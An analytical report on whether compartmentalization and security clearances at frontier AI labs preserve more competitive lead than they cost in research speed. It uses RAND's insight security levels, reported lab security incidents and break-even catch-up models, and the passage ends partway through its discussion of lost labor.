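# When does secrecy at a frontier AI lab preserve more lead than it costs?

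## What a frontier lab keeps secret and what a lead is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Much of what separates such a company from its competitors is research knowledge, which it can hide by dividing its staff into groups that each see only part of the work, or by vetting people before they see any of it. Researchers make much of their progress by reading each other's code and asking each other questions, so restricting these slows the lab down. Without restrictions, though, a rival may copy the lab's results and catch up without having done the research. In this narrow sense, secrecy is worthwhile when it protects more of the lab's lead than the lab loses by working more slowly.

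### Weights and insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They form one very large file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, includes in this category neural network designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for refining a model after its main training run, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run.

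A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, forbid copies on laptops and throttle the connections that leave the data center, so that a thief has to move a conspicuous amount of data over a slow connection. But some researchers still kept weights on their own machines, according to *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025) on protecting data centers. Insights are harder to contain, even in principle, because the same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal memo and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and securing one copy does little to protect the others.

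In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) estimates that stealing a frontier model's weights requires getting about 2 terabytes a month out of the lab, while stealing the lab's insights requires about 1 kilobyte. He gets the kilobyte by ranking everything the lab learned in the past month by usefulness, keeping the top 10 kilobytes of text, and taking a tenth of that, which is roughly a paragraph. (He describes the ratio as around a million, but his two figures give two billion. His argument doesn't depend on the difference.) He also estimates that around 1,000 employees have fairly broad access to a leading lab's insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are rough estimates, but it is hard to dispute that insights take far less data to steal than weights. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that even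 the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights and stolen insights also benefit the thief differently. Stolen weights are useful at once, with no further research, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. A stolen insight can't be run, but as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A company that had obtained the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model on the day of the theft but better models in every generation after that, provided it already had the chips, data and engineers to train large models. A criminal gang can do little with a training recipe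 except sell it, but a rival lab close behind the leader can use nearly all of it, which is why insights matter so much to the length of a lead.

Insights also stop being exclusive, some within weeks and others after years, depending on how soon somebody else has the same idea. Customers can sometimes spot an insight in the product, as happened with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Once such a product is on sale, secrecy cannot protect the basic idea, though it may still protect the details of how to make it work.

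### Compartmentalization and clearances

Compartmentalization means dividing a project so that each person sees only the information they need for their task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. In a lab without compartments, she asks over chat, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop.

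In a lab with formal compartments, Dr. Chen's team and the recipe's team work under different codewords. The owner of the recipe's compartment has to authorize any answer to her question. A researcher inside the compartment then writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a logged channel, where the monitoring system raises an alert because the two groups have never exchanged anything. Dr. Chen gets her answer later and never sees the recipe. If the summary omits a detail that would have changed her mind, probably nobody will notice.

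A clearance is formal vetting that a person must pass before seeing protected information. At the strictest level of RAND's scheme, a national vetting process decides who may see the most sensitive insights, so Dr. Chen might have to wait for clearance before starting, and a foreign colleague might never get it. Once cleared, she would leave her phone outside the secure area, work on the recipe only inside it, and pass a screening on her way out. If the lab considered a conference trip risky, she would need a security review and a senior manager's approval to go. She might also have to live on or next to the site.

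A lab can use either measure alone. It may vet everyone and then let them talk freely, or wall off projects among people it has barely vetted.

### Months of lead and gaps in capability

A lead is how far one lab is ahead of a rival, measured in months of progress at the leading lab's normal pace. If the rival reaches in October the point the leader reached in July, and the leader has worked at its usual speed in between, the lead is three months.

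How much the two labs' systems differ depends on how fast the field is progressing as well as on how many months separate them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms multiply "effective compute" (the computing power that older methods would need for the same result) about threefold a year, and that the computing power spent on training frontier models grows about fivefold a year. At those rates, a three-month lead is a factor of about 2 in effective compute, and algorithms alone account for a factor of about 1.3 (own calculation). The two labs' models would probably feel similar to use.

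Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems did most of the research and algorithmic progress ran ten times as fast. Three calendar months would then bring thirty months of progress at the old pace, and algorithms alone would put the leader ahead by a factor of nearly 16. Similarly, in Dean's scenario, a calendar lead of about six months starts to matter more once models speed up research, because an advantage in research speed can compound.

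Even when progress keeps a steady pace, the gap between a leader and its rival can grow in absolute terms. The Decoder reported that the length of task AI models can complete has risen exponentially, based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. If that length doubled every four months (an illustrative rate), a leader three months ahead would manage tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes when its rival managed one hour, and tasks of about 27 hours when its rival managed 16. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview already falls in that range, so this scale gives only a rough idea of the gap between the most capable models.

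AI companies want a lead largely for commercial reasons. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes labs that seek trillion-dollar valuations and want their trade secrets safe when they list their shares. Governments want a lead for national power, and RAND's report warns that a country with stolen algorithms could partly make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Some safety researchers value a lead mainly for the time it gives them. In the summer of 2026, staff at major AI developers signed a letter asking for an international slowdown to let safety research catch up, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A lab that is months ahead could slow down alone for a while and keep its lead.

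### What labs restrict now

OpenAI's restrictions are the best documented. In July 2025 The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, described "information tenting" at the company. Employees could access only the projects they had permission for, and only those with permission for the reasoning model o1 could discuss it while it was new. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the restrictions covered code and data as well as conversations. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and introduced fingerprint scans. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also reports closer vetting of staff.

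OpenAI had begun tightening secrecy in 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to give it some of the stronger model's abilities. Tents do not prevent distillation, because it requires only access to the stronger model's answers.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices later told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. Both accounts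 could be true if OpenAI restricted access to a few flagship projects and left the rest fairly open.

Plumb (2026) reported in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that in July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, took under 72 hours to get from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum to the company's shared code repository. They reached the repository through an employee's environment for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code.

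In late October another startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic and reached chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. A few days later OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defenses.

Labs seem to guard model architecture, the internal design of a model, most closely. In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones while looking for the source of a leak about its designs. The company fired the three about a week later. OpenAI says they broke its rules for sensitive information, a position also reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers dispute this and say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside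 the company.

Anthropic draws the line in much the same place. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have, but withheld model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Before METR published its findings in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed material "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can infer from such choices what a lab thinks its rivals could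 use, but not how many months the rivals would gain.

All this probably falls well short of protection against a determined state. RAND defines five insight security levels (ISLs), and only the top two are meant to protect against state operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers have probably already reached the first two. Thiergart guessed in May 2025, from her dealings with the companies, that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 of RAND's older scale for weights and moving toward level 3, with some well below. Dean thought insights were less secure than weights, and speculated that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some insights.

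Those two estimates are from spring 2025, and OpenAI at least has tightened its rules since. Biometric access and offline systems are on RAND's list for level 4. But to reach a level, a lab must meet every requirement on that level's list and on the lists below it. Hacktron's three researchers also got in within days, though they never tried the restricted repositories. The state operation RAND has in mind at level 4 has about 100 specialists, a year to work and up to $10 million. The press accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention two level 5 measures, government-grade clearances and a ban on working on insights from home.

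Speed is one reason for stopping there. Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's spokesperson responded to such criticism by saying that the company invests heavily in security. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a person who spoke to Reuters for NDTV's story, so they no longer work on the product.

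## How to calculate the break-even slowdown

"Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, responds to the worry that strict security would slow American labs down too much. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that America would be better off keeping 90% of its research speed as an edge over China than keeping 0% because China had stolen everything. This is hard to disagree with as stated, but it relies on many assumptions.

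Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy holds only if secrecy slows research by only about 10%, a figure he gives as an example, not an estimate. It also requires that China would immediately get all of the labs' research without secrecy and none of it with secrecy. Chinese labs must also make little progress on their own, because any progress they make reduces the lead the labs gain by working at 90% speed.

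He defends some of these premises. He thinks a lab can protect its algorithmic secrets because probably only dozens of people there need the key details of any one breakthrough, and a lab can vet and monitor that many. Trading firms, he notes, keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He also expected labs everywhere to run short of training data, and Chinese labs to stay stuck unless they got hold of American ideas for solving the problem. But in the same chapter he says that China may well build more computing power than the United States. Both claims can be true only if the extra chips are of little use without the stolen ideas.

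Total theft is probably the weakest premise. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights and still trails by three to six months through 2028, mainly because it has less computing power. This is a forecast, so it can't establish how much actually leaks, but AI Futures Project takes theft very seriously and still doesn't end up near 0%.

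When a rival gets only some of the leader's ideas and has some of its own, the choice is no longer between 90% and 0%, and whether secrecy preserves more lead than it loses depends on the figures in each case.

### Break-even over a fixed period

Call the slowdown c: the fraction of its research speed that the leader loses to secrecy. Over T months, secrecy costs the leader cT months of progress. Leakage is any route by which a rival gains from the leader's work without the leader's consent, theft included. If leakage would have erased L months of lead over the same period, and the secrecy measures stop a fraction p of it (the preventable share), then secrecy saves pL months. The break-even slowdown, c*, is the one at which the cost equals the saving:

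c* = pL / T

(The formulas here and below are an own derivation, and the inputs in the examples are illustrative unless a source is named.)

For example, a lab might expect to lose 4.8 months of lead to leaks over the next two years and think secrecy could prevent half of that. Secrecy would then save it 2.4 months, or 10% of the 24 months, so the break-even slowdown is 10%. If secrecy slowed research by 8%, the lab would end up about half a month further ahead than without it, while a 15% slowdown would leave it 1.2 months worse off.

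Secrecy also has a cost that the lab pays only once. Somebody has to split up the code repositories, vet the existing staff, build the secure rooms and teach everyone the new rules, and research suffers in the meantime. If this sets the lab back by K months, the formula becomes

c* = (pL − K) / T

If K is one month, the break-even slowdown in the example falls from 10% to about 5.8%. If K is 2.4 months, the break-even slowdown is zero, so the measures wouldn't be worth installing even if they caused no further slowdown.

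The one-off delay from installing secrecy measures matters more over a shorter period. If leaks continued at the same rate but the lab only cared about its lead over the next 12 months, secrecy would save 1.2 months. Installation would take up one of those months, so the break-even slowdown would be less than 2%. Over ten months, it would be zero, because secrecy would save only as much time as installation takes.

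Aschenbrenner also expects the US government to demand a security crackdown eventually, perhaps when superintelligence is very close, and thinks that imposing extreme measures all at once would hurt research much more than building them up gradually. A late crackdown would combine a large K with a small T, so although he gives no figures, the formula seems to support this part of his argument. But starting early means the lab works at reduced speed for more months. It is clearly better only if the measures preserve roughly as much lead along the way as the slower work loses.

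### Break-even in a continuing race

The fixed-period formula treats L as a given number, but how much a rival can gain from leaks depends on how far behind it is. A lab that is one week ahead has about one week of progress to lose. Secrecy that widens the lead also leaves more to leak, so it is better to track the lead month by month.

Let g be the lead in months. The rival's speed without leaks, r, is how fast it would advance on its own, as a fraction of the leader's normal speed. The leak rate, λ, is the fraction of the current lead that leakage erases each month when nobody tries to stop it. Under secrecy, the leader advances by 1 − c each month. The rival advances by r through its own research and by λ(1 − p)g through the leaks that remain. The lead therefore changes each month by

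(1 − c) − r − λ(1 − p)g

Without secrecy, c and p are both zero and the lead changes by 1 − r − λg. The difference between the two is pλg − c. Secrecy therefore pays at once, in the sense that the leader is soon further ahead than it would have been otherwise, if

c < pλg

This is the fixed-period rule again, with λg as the months of lead that leak each month.

What happens later is a bit different, because the lead eventually stops changing. As it grows, the leaks grow with it, until they cancel out the leader's advantage in speed. Without secrecy, this happens at a lead of (1 − r)/λ months. With secrecy, it happens at (1 − c − r)/(λ(1 − p)) months. A leader that starts from a steady lead will end up with a larger one if

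c < p(1 − r)

The break-even condition doesn't depend on the leak rate. At a steady lead, leaks must equal the leader's speed advantage, 1 − r, because otherwise the lead would still be changing. Secrecy can save a fraction p of that amount, whatever the leak rate. A higher leak rate shortens the lead in both cases, but doesn't affect whether the lead is longer with secrecy or without it.

If a rival would advance at 80% of the leader's speed on its own and the leak rate is 5% a month, the steady lead is 0.2/0.05, or four months. At that lead, leaks give the rival 0.2 months of progress each month, or 4.8 months over two years, as in the earlier example. If secrecy stops half the leakage, the break-even slowdown is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The table shows how other slowdowns would change an initial four-month lead.

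| Slowdown | Lead after 24 months | Eventual steady lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8 months | 8 months |
| 5% | 4.9 months | 6 months |
| 10% | 4.0 months | 4 months |
| 15% | 3.1 months | 2 months |
| 20% | 2.2 months | 0 months |

The lead takes about 28 months to get halfway to its new level, so a lab that gives up 5% of its speed for two years gains less than a month of lead in that time. If the race will be over in two years, the eventual gain of two months is mostly irrelevant.

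If a leader doesn't start from a steady lead, the immediate and long-run tests can give different results. Suppose it is eight months ahead, perhaps because it kept a breakthrough quiet for a while, and its rival is otherwise as before. A 15% slowdown passes the immediate test, since pλg is 20%, but fails the long-run test of 10%. The leader would be better off with secrecy for about 28 months and worse off after that. For a leader only one month ahead, a 5% slowdown fails the immediate test but passes the long-run one. Secrecy would leave it worse off for 16 months, though never by more than a tenth of a month, and its lead would eventually settle at six months instead of four. In this model, then, a small lead is a poor reason to put off measures that cause little slowdown, and a large lead can make measures that cause a lot of slowdown look better than they are.

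In a continuing race, a lab also recovers part of the time it loses installing its secrecy measures (K), because the delay shortens its lead and a shorter lead loses less to leaks. If the lab starts four months ahead and K is one month, the break-even slowdown over two years is about 7%, compared with 5.8% under the fixed-period formula. In a long enough race, K has almost no effect on the break-even slowdown.

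Testing measures one at a time also helps, because a package can beat having no secrecy even if one of its parts shortens the lead. With the same rival and leak rate, if vetting alone stopped 40% of leakage and slowed research by 2%, the steady lead would rise from four months to six. If the lab then added compartments that stopped another 10% of the original leakage and slowed research by another 5%, the steady lead would fall to 5.2 months. The whole package would still beat having no secrecy, but the lab would do better with vetting alone.

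### Between total theft and an equal rival

Aschenbrenner's comparison is an extreme case of the continuing race, in which the rival makes no progress of its own (r = 0) and secrecy stops every leak (p = 1). The lead then grows by 1 − c each month, which is 0.9 for a 10% slowdown. Without secrecy, and with an extremely high leak rate, the lead stays at about zero. His two percentages are in effect how fast the lead grows in these two cases.

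With those inputs, p(1 − r) is 100%, so any slowdown short of a complete halt would be worth accepting, whether it is 10% or 60%. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on r and p. The table gives the break-even slowdown from a steady lead for less extreme values of both.

| Rival's speed without leaks (r) | Secrecy stops 25% of leakage | Secrecy stops 50% | Secrecy stops all |
|---|---|---|---|
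| 0 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown is still well worth accepting against a rival half as fast as the leader, even if secrecy stops only a quarter of the leakage. Against a rival 90% as fast, even perfect secrecy would only just offset the slowdown.

When the rival is as fast as the leader (r = 1), no slowdown is worthwhile in the long run, because the leader has only a head start and any slowdown eventually lets the rival overtake it. Secrecy can still help for a while. For example, a leader might start four months ahead, with the same leak rate of 5%, and use secrecy that stops half the leaks but slows it by 5%. For about 28 months, its lead is larger than it would have been without secrecy. But the gain is never more than a quarter of a month, and the rival overtakes the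 leader after about 44 months. Without secrecy, the rival would have kept getting closer but never quite caught up.

### Catch-up models in economics

Economists have used equations like these since the 1960s to explain how poorer countries catch up with richer ones. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) proposes two models of how quickly the technology in use follows the best available knowledge. Nelson and Phelps wanted to explain the economic value of education, having noticed that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner.

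In Nelson and Phelps's simpler model, what people use today is what was known a fixed number of years ago. For an AI lab, this would mean that every insight eventually reaches the rival and secrecy only delays it. If secrecy stretched the delay from four months to five, the leader could lose up to 20% of its speed without shrinking its lead, because five months at 80% speed produce as much progress as four months at full speed (own calculation). Nelson and Phelps weren't satisfied with the fixed delay, partly because people should adopt a technique sooner when it is more profitable.

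In Nelson and Phelps's other model, the follower improves in proportion to its distance from the frontier. The gap settles at a level that rises with the frontier's speed and falls with the follower's learning speed. Secrecy would reduce the first by c and the second by p, so the gap would widen if c were smaller than p. This break-even value is p(1 − r) with r = 0, since the follower in this model learns only from others. Nelson and Phelps called both models "excessively simple".

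*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) models a follower that also innovates on its own. In the long run, the follower grows as fast as the leader but stays behind. The proportional gap equals the difference between their own innovation rates divided by the speed of diffusion, which has the same form as (1 − r)/λ. This gap compares two countries' productivity and is not measured in months, but the same logic applies.

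The closest model for AI is in economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies a leading country that slows down for safety while a follower keeps advancing, partly through its own research and partly through diffusion from the leader. When both work at constant speeds, the gap between them follows the same law as the lead above. Gan proves that if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research, and both continue long enough, the follower overtakes the leader. In the notation used here, this happens when the slowdown is greater than 1 − r.

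Gan fits the model to a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. Under the constant-speed version of these assumptions, about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, so on its own it would move at only a fifth of the leader's speed. Secrecy that stopped half the diffusion would then break even at a slowdown of 40% (own calculation). If the follower were eight months behind, diffusion would account for 58% of its progress and the break-even slowdown would fall to 29%. The AI Futures Project chose both the lead and the catch-up time by judgment, so these figures show how strongly the break-even slowdown depends on r but are not good evidence of r's actual value.

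Gan also calculates that if better security halved the diffusion rate, the time the follower needs to catch a stopped leader would rise by 2.9 months, from 12 to 14.9. But Gan leaves out how much the added security would slow the leader down beforehand, which might shorten its lead to begin with. The break-even rule is meant to account for that slowdown.

### Assumptions that could fail

Leakage may level off as the lead grows instead of staying proportional to it, because a rival that is far behind may lack the chips or engineers to use what it steals. Benhabib and Spiegel compared a proportional model with one in which diffusion weakens with distance. The two models give almost the same diffusion for a follower at 90% of the leader's level, but at half the leader's level, the weakening model gives only half as much. The weakening model fit data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 better.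 It implied that 27 countries had too little schooling to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. Countries over 35 years are a distant analogy for AI labs over two years, but followers that are far behind could easily have trouble absorbing advanced techniques in both cases.

The break-even slowdown is still p(1 − r) when leakage isn't proportional to the lead, as long as leakage rises with the lead and the lead would be steady without secrecy. The lead may grow by more or less than in the proportional case, though. The rule fails if leakage levels off before it can cancel the leader's speed advantage, because the leader then pulls away even without secrecy and there is less leakage for secrecy to prevent. For example, if r is 0.8 and leakage never exceeds 0.1 months of lead per month, stopping half of it justifies a slowdown of only 5%, where the rule would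 allow 10%.

The speeds may not be steady either. A rival that can no longer copy might put its people on original research, so that r goes up when p does. Benhabib and Spiegel mention a version of their model in which a country puts all its skilled people into imitation when it is far behind and into innovation when it is close. Any speed the rival gains this way reduces the break-even slowdown by the same amount. In the example with a break-even of 10%, a rival that responded to secrecy by going from 80% to 85% of the leader's speed would cut it to 5%. This effect seems to deserve more attention than it gets, because the rival's speed is partly a response to the leader but is easy to treat as independent of it.

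The leader's "normal speed" may also depend on how much leaks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, all the labs would slow down if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would still bear the danger its research creates. A lab that became better at keeping secrets might therefore race harder. The model is illustrative, and instant publication by every lab is much more extreme than ordinary leakage from one.

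Speeds also change when AI systems start to do the research, and a single theft during takeoff could be worth more than years of ordinary leaks, so that case needs a separate calculation. Even at steady speeds, a slowdown can distort measurements of the lead. If a leader works at 90% of normal speed and is four months of normal progress ahead, a rival moving at the same pace will reach the leader's current position about 4.4 months after the leader did. Someone who compared release dates would see a longer lead and might credit secrecy for the extra 0.4 months, which come only from the slowdown.

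Finally, the rule covers only one rival, and a frontier lab has several. The lab's slowdown is the same against each, but r and p differ. Suppose a foreign lab would advance at 40% of the leader's speed without leaks and a domestic competitor at 95%, and secrecy would stop half the leakage to each. The break-even slowdown is 30% against the foreign lab and 2.5% against the domestic one. A 10% slowdown would lengthen the lead over the foreign lab, but the domestic competitor would catch up and eventually overtake the leader. Leaks between the rivals complicate this further, since whatever the domestic competitor learns or discovers may then leak abroad. The AI Futures Project thinks that American and Chinese companies all constantly take each other's algorithmic advances by spying, hiring researchers, and studying papers and products. If so, the leader gains from leaks too, and may learn less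 from outsiders if it keeps its researchers away from them.

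## How much compartmentalization and clearances slow research

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the slowdown (c) for an AI lab. RAND's five insight security levels are still a good starting point because they list the rules researchers would have to follow. Some of those rules would take each researcher a few minutes a day, while others would remove people from the project.

### RAND's five levels

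RAND matches each level to the kind of attacker it is meant to stop. Level 1 is for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and level 2 is for a professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000. Level 3 is for ten professionals with up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee. Level 4 is for the state operation with 100 specialists described earlier, and level 5 is for a top-priority state operation with about 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion.

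The first two levels hardly affect research. At level 1, a lab installs monitoring software on its computers, turns off macros in office programs and keeps experimental models off the public internet. At level 2, it also encrypts disks, limits browser extensions, trains staff in security and follows a fixed procedure when someone leaves. Managers start to share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Dr. Chen, RAND's fictional researcher, can no longer look up the other team's recipe, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of that team, who sends a summary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the burden is minimal, and it's hard to see why these measures would take more than a percent or so of anyone's time.

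Researchers would start to notice the rules at level 3. Dr. Chen's question has to pass through codewords and logged channels. Researchers also can't use their own devices or USB drives for research, and software may stop them from taking screenshots or copying text into other programs. They browse the web in a separate environment that opens only approved sites. Administrator rights expire after a set period, and engineers who still need them have to ask again. Someone also has to review each piece of outside software used to train or run models. Since machine learning depends heavily on open-source software, that review may be more of a nuisance than the codewords. Still, defense contractors already work under similar constraints.

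At level 4, the production systems that handle the most sensitive insights have no connection to the internet, and the secure buildings have no Wi-Fi. Employees can work remotely only from a few approved locations. They need permission for some foreign travel, and those with access to the top secrets must report any relationship that could expose them to pressure. The lab reviews their papers and blog posts before publication. People in the most privileged roles must take vacations and rotate duties, so that whoever fills in might notice misuse. Dr. Chen's question now needs approval from two people, and anything she writes using the answer falls under the same export restrictions as the answer.

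Level 4 also bans AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. The ban would seriously handicap most software companies, but a frontier lab can run its own model inside the isolated network. The compartments may be a bigger problem for such a lab than the ban. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access to a company's code could reveal one team's secrets to another. The lab would probably have to give each compartment an assistant that can't see other compartments' code, which would make the assistant less useful.

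Level 5 adds the national clearances, the ban on working from home and the possible on-site housing described earlier. Nobody can work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and moving between them requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes to administrators who aren't cleared for its technical content, then to two researchers who write a summary together, then to a security officer who checks it. Two people then oversee the handover of the answer on a removable drive at a designated point. The lab can't relax these rules in an emergency, even if its systems are down.

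### What RAND's experts disputed

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on the judgments of 20 experts, ten who met for two days in May 2025 and ten who took part separately. They also interviewed eight experts. The participants rated how feasible each attack was and how well each countermeasure would work, but not how much the countermeasures would slow research, so RAND has no percentage for the slowdown at any level.

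The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about the need for compartments and protection against insiders, but they disagreed about expensive physical measures. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

Measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture were also highly controversial. Few experts on either side denied that strong security was needed or that it would have substantial drawbacks. They mainly disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organization. Calculating a break-even slowdown could help settle that, but only if someone could also estimate the actual slowdown.

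The panel's agreement that these measures slow research substantially is some evidence that they do. But only one participant had expertise in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership. The panel was well placed to judge what attackers can do, but probably knew less about how often a model designer needs a quick conversation with someone on another team.

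Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strict security to interfere with work more when it protects insights than when it protects weights, because protecting insights requires the lab to restrict whom people talk to, where they work and what they carry. An estimate of how much protecting weights slows research would therefore probably understate how much protecting insights slows it.

### Sources of delay

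The most obvious way compartmentalization and clearances slow research is by making researchers wait for approval, and the delay can be longer than the time spent on paperwork. Suppose a project consists of ten experiments, each of which takes a working week and depends on the result of the one before. If each experiment also needs a day to get approved, the project takes 60 working days instead of 50, so it advances about 17% more slowly. The researchers may lose almost no working time, because they can do something else on the waiting days, but the result still comes two weeks later, and so does any work that depends on it.

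Compartments also reduce the number of colleagues a researcher can consult. If a lab divides 100 researchers into five equal compartments, about 81% of the possible pairs can no longer talk freely about their work (own calculation). Most of those pairs would never have had anything useful to discuss, so this doesn't mean that the lab loses 81% of its useful conversations. A sensible lab would also put people who work together in the same compartment, but it can't know in advance which two people will need each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working in two top compartments particularly hard on AI research because researchers often have to combine insights from several areas.

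Compartmentalization can also lead teams to duplicate work without ever finding out. Much of what a lab learns is that some promising idea doesn't work, and RAND's researchers counted this knowledge among algorithmic insights when they analyzed the workshop. A team that can't see another team's failed experiments may repeat them, which wastes time and, with large training runs, computing power. Managers with access to both compartments could prevent some of the waste, but at level 5 nobody is supposed to have access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

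Researchers also lose access to models. The more people who can run experiments directly on the newest model, the more ways a thief has to reach it, so a secure lab has to limit both who runs them and what they do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI labs to be able to resist the most capable states. "SL5" is the top level of RAND's older scale for the security of model weights. Under the draft, any system with direct access to a protected model's weights sits in a "Weight Enclave", where nobody can write and run code interactively, and all code has to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. A researcher studying the model's internals couldn't change a line of code, look at the result and then change another. This would hamper some safety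 research as well as the work that makes models more capable.

Even ordinary material from outside arrives more slowly. Under the draft, all external data, including code and training data, waits in a separate area until automated screening clears it, and people examine at least a sample of what the screening flags. This is meant to stop attackers from sabotaging a model through its training data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks by sophisticated attackers, so the screening would slow research while giving only partial protection.

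Compartmentalization may also help research in some ways. A researcher with fewer channels to follow has fewer interruptions, and a team that has to write a careful summary for outsiders may understand its own results better. These benefits seem unlikely to offset much of the loss at levels 4 and 5, but they could matter at level 3.

### Slow vetting and excluded staff

Clearances reduce the number of researchers available for protected work. A government background investigation can take months, and a new researcher can't do protected work in the meantime unless the lab grants provisional access. If a lab with 1,000 researchers hired 300 a year and each waited six months, 150 of them, or 15% of the research staff, would be waiting at any given time. Long waits for clearance therefore slow a fast-growing lab more than a stable one.

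Existing staff also have to wait for clearances when the rules first come in. If 30% of a lab's research labor were unavailable for six months, the lab would fall behind by roughly one month of normal progress (own calculation, using the conversion below). This would be part of the one-off delay, K. If everyone had to stop work until they were cleared, the delay would be the full six months, which is more than many labs could regain through secrecy.

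Some people will never get a clearance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give cleared "U.S. persons" as an example of who might qualify at level 5, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. Frontier labs recruit worldwide, so this could exclude a substantial part of their workforce, including people who developed the insights in question. How much this slows research depends on what the excluded researchers do next. A lab could keep them on projects that need no clearance, but those projects would presumably be less important, and they couldn't follow the lab's best work.

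Staff excluded by a nationality rule could leave for a rival and take what they know with them. RAND's experts judged that even the least capable attackers could feasibly exploit former employees. The rule can therefore slow research further and increase the leakage it was meant to prevent, at least in the first year or two, before the leavers' knowledge goes out of date. Travel bans and compulsory housing might also drive away people who could pass the vetting but have offers from companies without such rules.

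### From lost labor to lost progress

Losing 20% of a lab's research labor may slow its progress by less than 20%, because progress also depends on computing power. If researchers are already waiting for chips to run their experiments, the lab can lose some researchers and still keep its chips in use.

As a rough starting point, suppose that ten times as much research labor would make progress only about three times as fast with the same computing power. If progress is proportional to a constant power of labor, that power is about 0.48, since 10^0.48 ≈ 3. A lab that lost 20% of its effective labor would then progress at about 90% of its normal speed (0.8^0.48 ≈ 0.90), and one that lost half would progress at about 72%.

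The tenfold-to-threefold assumption isn't a measurement, and it covers only gains in labor. Losing labor could have a different effect. A lab with ten times the researchers would gain relatively little because it would run out of chips, but a lab with half the researchers might leave chips idle because nobody is available to design the experiments. Economists call such inputs poor substitutes. The last column of the table uses one standard formula for poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds), fitted to the same assumption about tenfold labor. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

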